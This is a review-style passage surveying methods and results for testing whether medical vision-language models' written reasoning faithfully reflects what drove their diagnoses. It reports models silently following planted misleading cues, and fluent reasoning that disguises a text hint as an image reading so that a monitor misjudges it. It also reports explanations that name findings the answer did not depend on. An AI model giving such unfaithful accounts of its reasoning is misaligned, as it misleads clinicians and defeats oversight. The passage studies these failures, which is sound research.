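# Does training on counterfactual explanations make a vision-language model's stated reasoning more faithful to its diagnosis?

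## What it means for stated reasoning to be faithful to a diagnosis

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Medical VLMs draft radiology reports and answer questions about scans, and many write several sentences of reasoning before giving a diagnosis. Researchers usually call this text a chain of thought. "Stated reasoning" is more neutral because it leaves open whether the text describes the process that led to the diagnosis.

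Some developers train VLMs on reasoning that describes what would be different if another diagnosis were true. This training might make the stated reasoning a more accurate account of how the model reaches its diagnosis, or it might make the reasoning more convincing without changing how the model reaches it.

### From a scan to an answer

*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind most conversational medical VLMs. A vision encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into numbers, extracts features from the scan. A smaller component, often called a projector, converts these features into visual tokens, which have the same format as the word fragments a language model takes as input. The language model receives the visual tokens with the user's question and any clinical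 history, then writes its response one token at a time. Each new token can depend on everything before it.

When a model reasons before answering, the diagnosis is the last few tokens of its response. The model generates those tokens with access to the scan and the prompt as well as the reasoning it has just written, so nothing in the design forces the diagnosis to follow from the reasoning. Mehmood and colleagues warn that a generated rationale does not by itself demonstrate faithful reasoning.

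### Accuracy, plausibility, faithfulness and visual grounding

A model's diagnosis is accurate if it matches the reference diagnosis. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Later work still cites the paper for these two definitions.

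Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would already have to understand how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. So a radiologist who rates a model's reasoning is measuring its plausibility. Comparing the model's reasoning with an expert's has a similar problem. The expert describes how the case should be read, but when the model's diagnosis is wrong, a faithful explanation has to describe the model's mistake.

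An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs.

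Visual grounding in the full sense means that a model's stated findings and its answer depend on the relevant part of the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimal working definition, under which a model relies on the image if its prediction changes when someone removes the image or makes it uninformative. A model could meet this definition by reading a marker that one hospital prints on its films, if patients at that hospital more often have the disease. Such a marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being medical evidence for it.

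A model's accuracy does not show that its diagnoses are grounded in the image. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conviction Without Evidence* that a model can infer a correct diagnosis from the written case description without using the scan. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) note in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* that a correct answer cannot show that the model used the image unless the test varies the image.

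Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, divide a chain of thought into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw inferences from what came before. They call a perception step "visually faithful" if it describes the image correctly. A step can do this without having influenced the answer, so visual faithfulness is closer to grounding than to faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

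### An example: pulmonary oedema or pneumonia

Suppose a doctor asks a VLM whether a breathless patient's chest radiograph shows pneumonia or pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs, here from a failing heart). The request form mentions known heart failure.

*Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part II)* (Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues, 2009) lists signs that help distinguish oedema caused by heart failure from pneumonia. Oedema from heart failure tends to come with an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and septal lines (thin lines that appear when fluid collects in the partitions of the lung). In more advanced cases, opacities spread from the centre of the chest on both sides in a "batwing" pattern. Pneumonia more often starts as patchy consolidation (areas where fluid or pus has replaced air) or as an ill-defined opacity in one segment of the lung.

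The signs of pneumonia and heart failure overlap. Air bronchograms, which are air-filled airways that stand out against opaque lung, occur in both, and in heart failure they usually appear in the right upper lobe. Oedema can affect only one lung, and some bacterial pneumonias are symmetrical enough to look like oedema.

Suppose also that this patient has oedema, and that the film shows septal lines, a large heart, batwing opacities and an air bronchogram in the right upper lobe. The table lists four ways a model might respond.

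| What produced the answer | What the model writes | Answer | Plausible? | Visually grounded? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Known heart failure" on the request form | The film shows septal lines and a large heart | Oedema (right) | Yes | No | No |
| "Known heart failure" on the request form | The history of heart failure makes oedema likely | Oedema (right) | Weakly, as a reading of a film | No | Yes |
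| The air bronchogram, misread as a sign of infection | There is an air bronchogram, so this is pneumonia | Pneumonia (wrong) | To some readers | Yes | Yes |
| The septal lines | The heart is large and there are batwing opacities | Oedema (right) | Yes | Yes | No |

In the top row, the stated findings match the film only by luck, since the model would have written the same about a blank image. The problem in the bottom row is harder to detect. The model based its diagnosis on the lungs, the diagnosis is right, and every sentence describes something that is really there, so a radiologist checking the reasoning against the film would find nothing to correct. But the model would have given the same answer if the heart were smaller and the central lungs clearer, so the text misreports which findings the diagnosis depended on.

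### Two links and a way round them

In the favourable case, the image determines the findings that the model writes, and those findings determine the diagnosis:

image → stated findings → answer

Reasoning is causally grounded when both links hold. If the link from findings to answer is missing, a model may describe the film correctly but base its diagnosis on something else. If the link from image to findings is missing, a model may report septal lines on a film that has none, perhaps because the request mentions heart failure, and then reason soundly from them to oedema.

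A model can also go directly from the image or the prompt to the answer, bypassing its stated reasoning. According to Uppaal and colleagues, internal features in VLMs can lead straight to the answer through spurious correlations or expectations learned from language, and the chain of thought then justifies the answer after the fact. *Correlation or Causation* (2025), which analyses text-only models, describes the same structure as a common cause, in which a hidden belief produces both the reasoning and the answer. The two can therefore agree even though neither led to the other. The paper separates this from "isolation", in which the question alone determines the response, as when a model has memorised the answer. According to the paper, real models are likely to mix genuine reasoning with explanation after the fact, which fits the view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

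Stated reasoning is a mediator when the image affects the answer through it. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) use this idea to ask whether a medical VLM's reasoning drove its answer or merely accompanied it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) defines faithfulness in terms of mediation. A model is faithful if its final decision causally depends on the intermediate text, so that a relevant change to the text brings a matching change in the decision. *CASE* (2026) sets a stricter ideal, in which the answer depends only on the chain of thought. For a radiograph, the model would choose the diagnosis from the written findings alone, without access to the image.

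*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) breaks faithfulness into three requirements, using P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. For a VLM, P would include the image.

- **Sufficiency:** the text contains enough to settle the answer. Formally, the uncertainty about the answer given the text, H(A | C), is low. "The lungs look abnormal" fails, because it fits oedema and pneumonia equally well.
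- **Completeness:** once the text is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero. A history of heart failure that sways the diagnosis and never appears in the reasoning breaks this requirement.
- **Necessity:** changing the text changes the answer. If someone replaces "septal lines" with "segmental consolidation" in the model's reasoning and the answer stays at oedema, the model was not using that sentence.

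Jia and colleagues stress that these properties are independent. Necessity also differs in kind, because reading transcripts cannot establish it. Testing it requires editing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. Tests of what the text leaves out often start with a similar intervention, changing the image or the prompt.

Reasoning can meet all three requirements even when its findings are invented. If a model describes septal lines that aren't on the patient's film and bases its diagnosis on them, the text is sufficient, complete and necessary, but the film hasn't influenced the diagnosis. In medicine, then, we must check both that the diagnosis depends on the text and, separately, that the findings come from the image.

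Faithfulness may not require mediation. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, an explanation written after the decision could still be accurate, just as a person can correctly report why they braked. But when the text has no influence on the answer, nothing in the process of producing the answer keeps the text accurate. Mediation is a reason to expect explanations to be faithful, and without it each explanation needs its own evidence of faithfulness.

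### Three things called counterfactual

A counterfactual describes how things would be if some fact were different. In work on medical VLMs, the word can refer to a statement about a disease, an altered image, or a statement about a model, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

"If this were pneumonia, we would expect patchy or segmental consolidation" is a medical claim about the disease. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) traces this style of reasoning to clinical education, in which teachers ask how a diagnosis would change if a key symptom were absent. A counterfactual trace is written reasoning of this kind. Developers can use these traces as training data. For example, *When Models Learn to Ask Why* (2026) introduces a dataset that combines causal reasoning chains, which run from anatomy through pathology to diagnosis,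 with counterfactual variants.

A counterfactual image is a scan in which someone has removed, added or replaced a finding and kept the rest the same. Gurram and colleagues use inpainting, which fills the area of a lesion with plausible generated tissue. The method suits compact lesions, and they left out diffuse chest findings. Pulmonary oedema would be difficult to edit this way, since it can spread through both lungs and often changes the outline of the heart.

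**Statements about the model.** "Without the septal lines I would have answered pneumonia" is a claim about the model's own behaviour. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, study a text-only version of such claims, in which a model edits an input just enough to change its own prediction. The ideal edit x′ minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), where x is the original input, f(x) is the model's prediction and d is a measure of distance. They measure faithfulness as the share of proposed edits that change the prediction. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) adds that the check must happen in a fresh conversation, because the model's original prediction could bias the second answer if it were still in view.

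Whether the sentence about pneumonia is true depends on how pneumonia looks on a film, not on which model writes it. The sentence about the septal lines is true only if this model would have changed its answer, and one way to test that is with a suitable counterfactual image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) draw a related distinction for text-only clinical questions, between whether the cited facts support the current answer and whether a model can name a realistic change that would favour another answer. They advise against merging the two into a single score.

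The two kinds of statement are related, because readers use an explanation to predict a model's later answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer who reads an explanation can predict the model's answer to a changed input. Likewise, a doctor who reads that pneumonia would have shown segmental consolidation will expect the model to answer "pneumonia" when a film shows it without signs of oedema.

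The question is whether learning to write true statements about diseases also makes a model's explicit or implied statements about itself true. It might, because a good counterfactual trace has to name the findings that separate two diagnoses. A model that learns to look for those findings and base its diagnosis on them would behave as its reasoning implies. But the contrast between oedema and pneumonia is textbook knowledge, so a model can reproduce it for any chest film, even one it did not use to reach its diagnosis.

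### How training acts on the text

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model to reproduce example outputs. Each example pairs a scan and a question with a written response, and training raises the probability of every token in that response given the tokens before it. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that examples with worked intermediate steps encourage models to write step-by-step analyses, and that developers often use this stage to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The training objective measures how closely the model's output matches the example. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that systems that learn from human-written explanations produce explanations that are mainly plausible, with no guarantee of faithfulness, and this caution applies to supervised fine-tuning too.

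Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In *Med-RewardBench* (2025), for example, the preferred responses came from a large VLM and the rejected ones from a much smaller member of the same family. The difference between the two responses determines what the model learns, so pairing a correct finding with an invented one has a different effect from pairing fluent prose with clumsy prose.

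In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *KEPO* (2026) uses a set-up typical of the simpler kind, in which the model makes eight attempts at each question about a medical image. An attempt gets one reward for containing reasoning and an answer in the right format, and another for choosing the correct option, but neither reward depends on what the reasoning says. Zafar and colleagues point out that a model can maximise a reward for correct answers by getting better at guessing from the question's wording, which already narrows the options in many medical multiple-choice questions. This training can therefore strengthen the direct route from prompt to answer while the model still writes about the scan.

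## Testing an explanation by changing the image or the prompt

A model that bases its diagnosis on the request form can give the same explanation as one that bases it on the image. To tell them apart, researchers record a model's answer and explanation, change one thing in the image or the prompt, and run the model again. They then check whether the output changed as the original explanation implied it would.

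For the breathless patient in the earlier example, the simplest change would be to delete "known heart failure" from the request form. If the model switches from oedema to pneumonia, the history influenced its diagnosis, and reasoning that mentioned only septal lines was incomplete. If the model still answers oedema, it may have ignored the history, or the history and the film may each have been enough on its own to produce that answer.

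Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can also change between two runs on identical input. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, handle this by running each question ten times with the change and ten times without it. They define the total effect of the change as

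TE = Pr(Y = 1 | X = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | X = 0)

where X records whether the change is present and Y whether the model gives the answer of interest. If a model picks option B in one run out of ten normally, and in seven out of ten after a hint towards B, the total effect is 0.6.

### Adding a cue to the input

A cue is a hint, such as a supposed expert's opinion, that researchers add to the input to test whether it affects the model's answer and whether the stated reasoning mentions that effect. Because the researchers know what they added, they can search the reasoning for any mention of it.

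Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) applied this method to chest radiographs in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. For a set of 1,000 annotated radiographs, a radiologist wrote 32 questions covering findings, the position of devices such as catheters, and comparisons between the two sides of the chest. The team added another radiologist's opinion or a leaked answer to the text, and a heat map, a bounding box (a rectangle around a region) or a black box to the image. Some cues pointed to the right answer and others to a wrong one.

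Each model answered with and without the alteration, and a language model then scored the reasoning. The causal attribution score measures whether the reasoning reports the alteration's influence on the answer, which is faithfulness about one known influence. The clinical fidelity score measures whether the reasoning mentions the observations needed for the answer without inventing any, which is closer to checking whether the findings are correct.

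Moll and colleagues had four radiologists score the reasoning as well, to check the automatic scores. The radiologists' scores agreed with the automatic ones at 0.67 for attribution and 0.39 for fidelity on Kendall's tau-b, a measure of rank agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no association. Agreement was only 0.09 for another score, which rated whether the tone of the reasoning was suitably confident. The radiologists did not agree much with each other about tone either.

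The six models were three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and three open models, MedGemma-4b-it, HealthGPT-M3 and LlamaV-o1. The Gemini models scored 25.0% on causal attribution and the open models scored 1.4%. The gap on clinical fidelity was much smaller, at 36.1% against 31.7%. Some open models matched the Gemini models on accuracy, so comparing only their answers would not have shown the difference in attribution. Text cues shifted the explanations more than image cues did. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may score differently.

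The attribution score needs careful interpretation, because when a model ignores a cue, there is no influence for its explanation to include. Moll and colleagues therefore separate the cases where the alteration changed the answer from those where it did not.

They also warn that a model can acknowledge a cue without grounding its answer in the image. Suppose a model writes, "A colleague suggested pneumonia, and I agree, because there is consolidation in the right lower lobe", about a film that shows no consolidation. The model has admitted the colleague's influence but invented a finding. A high attribution score would indicate that the model discloses outside opinions, but a doctor would still have to check whether the film supports the diagnosis.

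*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, November 2026) shows that how often a model discloses a cue can differ widely from how often it resists the cue. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, about the colours of polygons. They kept 50 scenes that the model answered correctly without cues, then added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong option. In another run, they used both the marks and a text hint for the same wrong option. The table gives counts of the model's responses.

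| Misleading cues | Followed and mentioned a cue | Followed without mentioning one | Resisted and mentioned a cue | Resisted without mentioning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image marks only | 4 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Image marks and text hint | 43 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The text hint raised the share of answers that followed the cues from 88% to 98%. Over the same 50 scenes, silent failures, in which the model followed a cue and mentioned none, fell from 80% to 12%. Counting only silent failures would have shown a large improvement even though the model made more mistakes. For 35 of the 49 wrong answers with both cues present, the explanation mentioned the text hint but not the marks on the image.

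Telling the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues did not make it more resistant to them. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried this on 40 matched scenes, silent failures fell from six to none, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer on 39. On a different task, with recoloured photographs, the same instruction raised the error rate from 83% to 95%.

The fall in silent failures is large and statistically robust, but the rise in errors from 88% to 98% is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. The team chose this comparison after the fact, and one of the four open models behaved differently on polygons. Adding the text hint also both strengthened the push towards the wrong answer and gave the model a cue that was easier to put into words. The result is best read as a counterexample to the idea that more disclosure means more resistance,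 not as evidence that disclosure causes errors.

Reasoning can also hide a cue by making it look like something the model read from the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used mathematics problems in which the image contained the whole question, so the misleading hint was the only text that bore on the answer. They then gave the reasoning to a second model, a monitor. When they asked the monitor whether a hint had influenced the answer, it did fairly well on models with special training in long reasoning, because those models tended to mention the hint. When they asked only whether the answer had come mainly from the text or the image, the monitor did poorly on the same models, because their long, fluent reasoning included the hint in what looked like a reading of the diagram. The second question is the more realistic test for a hospital, where nobody knows in advance which cue to look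 for.

Cue tests can also mislead in the other direction. Rahimiakbar and colleagues point out that a hint can influence an answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. A suggestion of pneumonia might lead a model to describe consolidation and then base its diagnosis on that description. The text would omit the suggestion but would still have determined the answer. A good score also covers only the cues that researchers thought to add, so a model that reports every planted opinion may still omit a shortcut it learned in training, such as relying on a hospital's marker on the film.

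### Editing what the explanation names

Researchers can also take the findings that a model does mention and change them in the image. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) automates this in four stages.

1. The model answers a question about an image and then, in the same conversation, explains its answer.
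2. A language model picks out the visual features that the explanation presents as decisive, such as the red colour of a car.
3. An image generator edits one of these features and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
4. The original model answers the same question about the edited image and explains its new answer. A language model then judges both.

The judge gives one point if the new answer is consistent with the edit (the prediction change score, PCS) and one point if the new explanation reflects it (the concept consistency score, NCC). The counterfactual consistency score for feature *i* is the product of the two:

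CCS_i = PCS_i × NCC_i

An explanation's score is the average score of the features it names. If a model passes both checks on one feature and only one on another, the features score 1 and 0, and the explanation scores 0.5.

Ding and colleagues tested five models on 120 questions about everyday photographs.

| Model | Answer consistent (PCS) | Explanation consistent (NCC) | Overall (CCS) |
|---|---|---|---|
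| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL-7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

These scores depend heavily on which language model acts as the judge. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.67 to 0.56, a drop as large as its lead over the next-best model. Changing the image generator made much less difference. The judge also chooses which features to edit, so the drop could come from either job.

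An edit can also change more than one thing. Ding and colleagues instructed the language model to alter only one element, but one of their worked examples turns a male firefighter into a woman and replaces the fire hose with a cello. If the model being tested then gives a different occupation, we can't tell which change caused it.

In a follow-up, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) add safeguards. They use software to outline the object that the edit should affect, then measure how much of the picture changed inside and outside the outline. They keep an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. The second limit is loose, because changing a quarter of the pixels outside the target on a chest film could easily alter other findings.

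They also recognise that an unchanged answer can be correct. If a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, the car is still recognisable without the headlights. The model passes if it still answers "car" and stops citing the headlights.

Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest of six models, with 0.60 on 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. The others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. All six adjusted their answers to the edits more reliably than they adjusted their explanations. In one example, the generator replaced a racket's strings with a solid surface, but the model still cited the strings. Two people also scored a sample of the edits. They agreed on 88 of 100 cases, and the automatic score matched their verdict on 83 of those 88.

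Allowing for unchanged answers avoids false alarms, but it also lets some unfaithful explanations through. The earlier model, for example, based its diagnosis of oedema on the septal lines but cited the large heart and the batwing opacities. If an editor made the heart smaller, the model might still answer oedema, which the remaining signs support, and cite only the batwing opacities. It would then pass, although its explanation still omitted the septal lines that determined the answer. Ding and colleagues accept this limit. They treat a failed test as evidence of unfaithfulness, and a pass as meaning only that the test detected none.

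Their images are not medical, and oedema is harder to edit out than a racket because its signs are spread across the chest. A film that shows severe oedema in one region and looks normal everywhere else may be unlike anything the model saw in training. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the missing finding or the unusual image.

### Checking which region of a radiograph drives the answer

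*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedGround-Bench to evaluate attribution methods, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's output. A radiologist's box around a finding can't be assumed to be the correct answer, because the model may have used something else, so MedGround-Bench keeps only the cases in which editing the boxed region changes the model's answer.

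The team started with 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?", each about a finding that experts had marked on a chest X-ray. They asked six open models these questions and applied three filters to each model's answers.

- **Correct answer:** the model must answer the original question correctly.
- **Edit inside the box:** an image editor called RadEdit removes the finding from the marked region, and the model must change its answer.
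- **Edits outside the box:** RadEdit alters the rest of the film in two separate versions, and the model must keep its answer both times.

The edits outside the box are the control. If a model changes its answer whenever someone tampers with the film, they will reveal it.

When models answered yes or no directly, only 1,880 of the 37,020 combinations of model and question remained, about 5%. When they reasoned step by step, 2,060 remained. On one of the three source datasets, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the direct questions correctly, but only 3% of its answers met all three conditions. MedGemma-4B, a related model with medical training, answered only 58% correctly, but 20% of its answers met all three. Every question concerned a finding that was present, so a model that tended to answer yes would look accurate but fail to change its answer when the finding disappeared.

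A case that fails the filter does not prove that the model ignored the finding. RadEdit may not have fully removed it, or the model may have used other evidence on the same film. Xiong and colleagues note that the filter may exclude findings that depend on the whole image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. An enlarged heart in heart failure is one such finding.

In the cases that passed, none of 11 existing attribution methods reliably located the verified region. Xiong and colleagues scored each method by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and verified regions divided by the total area they cover. For direct answers, the best method on each of the three datasets scored 39%, 14% and 23%. Two of those scores came from a method that marked such a large area that it included nearly all the evidence and much that was not evidence.

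One of the 11 methods was to ask the model where its evidence was, which scored 8%, 2% and 8%. Combining the request with MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in medical images, raised the scores to 38%, 8% and 22%, so the low scores were partly due to the models drawing poor boxes. Even so, a model's own account of where it looked is weak evidence about which region mattered.

The team's alternative, MedFocus, divides the chest into 11 anatomical regions, blanks out each one in turn, and measures how much less likely the model's original output becomes. For region *c* the score is

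Δ_c = Σ_t max(0, log p(y_t | original image) − log p(y_t | image without *c*))

where y_t is the *t*-th token of the output, and each probability also depends on the question and the tokens before it. The region with the largest score is the reported evidence. MedFocus also scores some groups of regions together, such as both lungs. It reached 54%, 15% and 33% on the three datasets, which is a clear gain on two of them and a very small one on the other.

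Because a blank rectangle is an unrealistic edit, Xiong and colleagues also blanked a region of the same size elsewhere on the film. That lowered the probability of the original answer far less, which suggests that the content of the region mattered more than the presence of a rectangle. MedFocus could help to check a written explanation by showing, for example, that a model cites the heart when its answer depends on the lower left lung. MedGround-Bench does not make that comparison, and its results concern attribution methods rather than the faithfulness of stated reasoning.

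### Predicting the model's answer to a changed case

Chen and colleagues split counterfactual simulatability, an observer's success at predicting a model's further answers from its explanation, into two measures. Precision is the share of predictions that match the model's actual answers, counting only the changed inputs on which the explanation implies an answer:

precision = (correct predictions) / (changed inputs with an implied answer)

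An explanation's generality is one minus the average similarity between the inputs for which it implies an answer. "Septal lines indicate oedema" is more general than "this patient's septal lines indicate oedema" because it implies answers for many different films. A general explanation can be imprecise, and Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between generality and precision.

Precision and plausibility were also almost uncorrelated (0.01 to 0.02), although people agreed moderately well with one another when rating plausibility (about 0.38). On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of roughly 80%. Those models are long out of date, but the near-zero correlation is a reason to be cautious about any training that rewards reasoning people find convincing.

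A precision of 80% can overstate how much an explanation helps, because the observer might have predicted many of the answers without it. Later studies therefore measure the observer's accuracy both with and without the explanation. Suppose an observer sees a radiograph and a model's diagnosis, then predicts the model's diagnoses for 100 altered versions of the image. If the observer gets 60 right without the explanation and 72 with it, the explanation improved accuracy by 12 percentage points.

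That gain might consist of 20 predictions that the explanation corrected and 8 that it made wrong. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gain would then run from 2 to 22 points, so 100 cases are barely enough to show that the explanation helped. High starting accuracy also limits the gain, since an observer who gets 92 right without the explanation can gain at most 8 points.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied the two-step procedure to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language-model judges. The average gain was about 0.30 for a weaker judge and 0.15 for a stronger one, which already predicted better without explanations. Reasoning written before the answer was no more useful than an explanation written afterwards.

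The gains also varied with how the researchers rewrote the questions. The judges could decline to guess, and on one set of questions the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than tossing a coin. Some of its improvement may therefore reflect a greater willingness to answer. Hong and Roth examine another bias, anchoring, in which a judge repeats the model's answer to the original question. An explanation might then appear useless because the judge ignored it.

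Results are worse on less orderly tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended prompts. Across five observer models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, ordinary explanations from two Qwen models gave no improvement over the transcript alone. Explanations from specially trained versions of those models were specific, confident and often wrong. As a result, they helped the weak observers but misled the strong ones, so testing with only a weak observer would have made the training look successful.

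Even when an explanation does improve an observer's predictions, it may reveal little about the particular model that wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), an observer model read a passage and predicted how three small language models would answer a second question about it. Step-by-step reasoning about the original question raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for explanations written after the answer. But reasoning from one model also helped the observer predict the others. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B added 24.0 points for predictions about Llama itself and an average of 18.2 points for predictions about the other two models.

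So about three-quarters of that gain came from information about the passage that helped predict any of the three models. Counterfactual traces are likely to raise the same problem, since a textbook contrast between two diseases helps an observer predict any model that knows some radiology. These prediction studies used only text. In a version for medical VLMs, the gain could count as evidence of faithfulness only if an explanation helped the observer predict the model that wrote it more than it helped predict other models.

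## Testing an explanation by changing the reasoning itself

Altering the image can change a model's answer even when the answer doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning. To test whether it does, researchers keep the image and question the same, edit the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes.

This method comes from work on text-only models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a large language model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered its reasoning in four ways.

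- **Early answering:** they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- **Adding mistakes:** a second model put an error into one sentence, and the original model wrote the rest of the reasoning from there.
- **Paraphrasing:** a second model reworded the text, in case the exact wording carried hidden information.
- **Filler tokens:** they replaced the reasoning with dots, in case the model only needed more computation before answering.

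Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, and replacing it with dots gave none of its benefit. The effect of cutting the reasoning short depended on the task. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. This may be because the model already answered 82% to 96% of the science questions correctly without reasoning, compared with 28% of the algebra problems.

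Adding a mistake to the reasoning can have unpredictable effects. In one example, the mistake led the model to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, so it changed its answer to 4.67%.

### Editing one clinical detail

CoT-Mediate, which Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues designed for medical VLMs, alters the model's finished reasoning and predicts the new answer in advance. The earlier cue tests by Moll and colleagues altered the input before the model had written anything.

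1. The model receives a medical image and a question, then writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model, changes one clinical detail in the reasoning. This can be the side of the body (laterality), or the presence, severity, size, location, density or diagnosis of an abnormality. GPT-4o-mini also supplies the implied answer, which is what a reader would answer from the edited text alone.
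3. Three quality gates filter the edits. The implied answer must differ from the original one, exactly one clinical detail must have changed, and the change must contradict the original rather than reword it.
4. The researchers give the edited reasoning back to the model and record its new answer.

These tests give the edited reasoning back to the model in two ways. In re-prompting, a new prompt presents the edited text under the label "Evidence" and tells the model to base its answer only on that text. In forced continuation, the edited text replaces the model's own reasoning, and the model writes only the answer, with nothing to indicate that someone else wrote the text.

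Each method's baseline is the model's answer when it receives its unedited reasoning in the same way, because showing a model its own reasoning as evidence can change its answer even without edits. Doing so changed 10.5% of the answers one model gave from the image alone, and 18.0% of the other's.

Let *b* be the baseline answer, *a** the implied answer and *a* the answer after the edit. An item is eligible if *a** differs from *b*, and its result falls into one of three classes:

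- **faithful mediation** if *a* = *a**
- **decoupled** if *a* = *b*
- **reactive-incoherent** if *a* is anything else

The two main scores are shares of the eligible items:

Mediation Faithfulness Score (MFS) = (faithful mediation items) / (eligible items)

Decoupling Rate (DR) = (decoupled items) / (eligible items)

As an invented example, suppose the question is "Is the consolidation in the right lung?" The model writes "There is patchy consolidation in the right lower lobe" and answers yes. The editor changes "right" to "left", so the implied answer is now no. If the model changes its answer to no, the item counts as faithful mediation. If it still answers yes, the item is decoupled. A reply of "lower lobe" would be reactive-incoherent. If the editor had changed "patchy" to "dense" instead, the implied answer would still be yes, so the item would not be eligible.

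Two controls help to interpret the scores. Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its clinical content shows how often rewording alone alters the answer. Replacing the scan with a plain grey image shows how much the scan kept the answer from changing. Bhowal and colleagues used this second control only with re-prompting.

### Results on radiology questions

Bhowal and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two small open medical models, on VQA-RAD, a set of questions that clinicians wrote about radiology images. The main results come from just over 500 closed questions per model, nearly all yes-or-no.

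| Model | Method | MFS | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Re-prompting | 33.3% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-Med | Forced continuation | 73.5% | 23.8% |
| MedGemma | Re-prompting | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| MedGemma | Forced continuation | 61.6% | 38.4% |

With the same edits, LLaVA-Med looks mostly unfaithful under re-prompting and mostly faithful under forced continuation. On the items eligible under both methods, forced continuation gave scores 39.8 points higher for LLaVA-Med and 4.9 points higher for MedGemma. Paraphrases changed at most 3.3% of answers, so rewording does not explain the scores. Bhowal and colleagues consider forced continuation the stronger test of mediation because it puts the edited text where the model's reasoning normally appears. They treat a re-prompting score as a lower bound.

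The researchers also prompted the models again with the same edited text under four source labels, this time without telling them to rely on it. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

| Label | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

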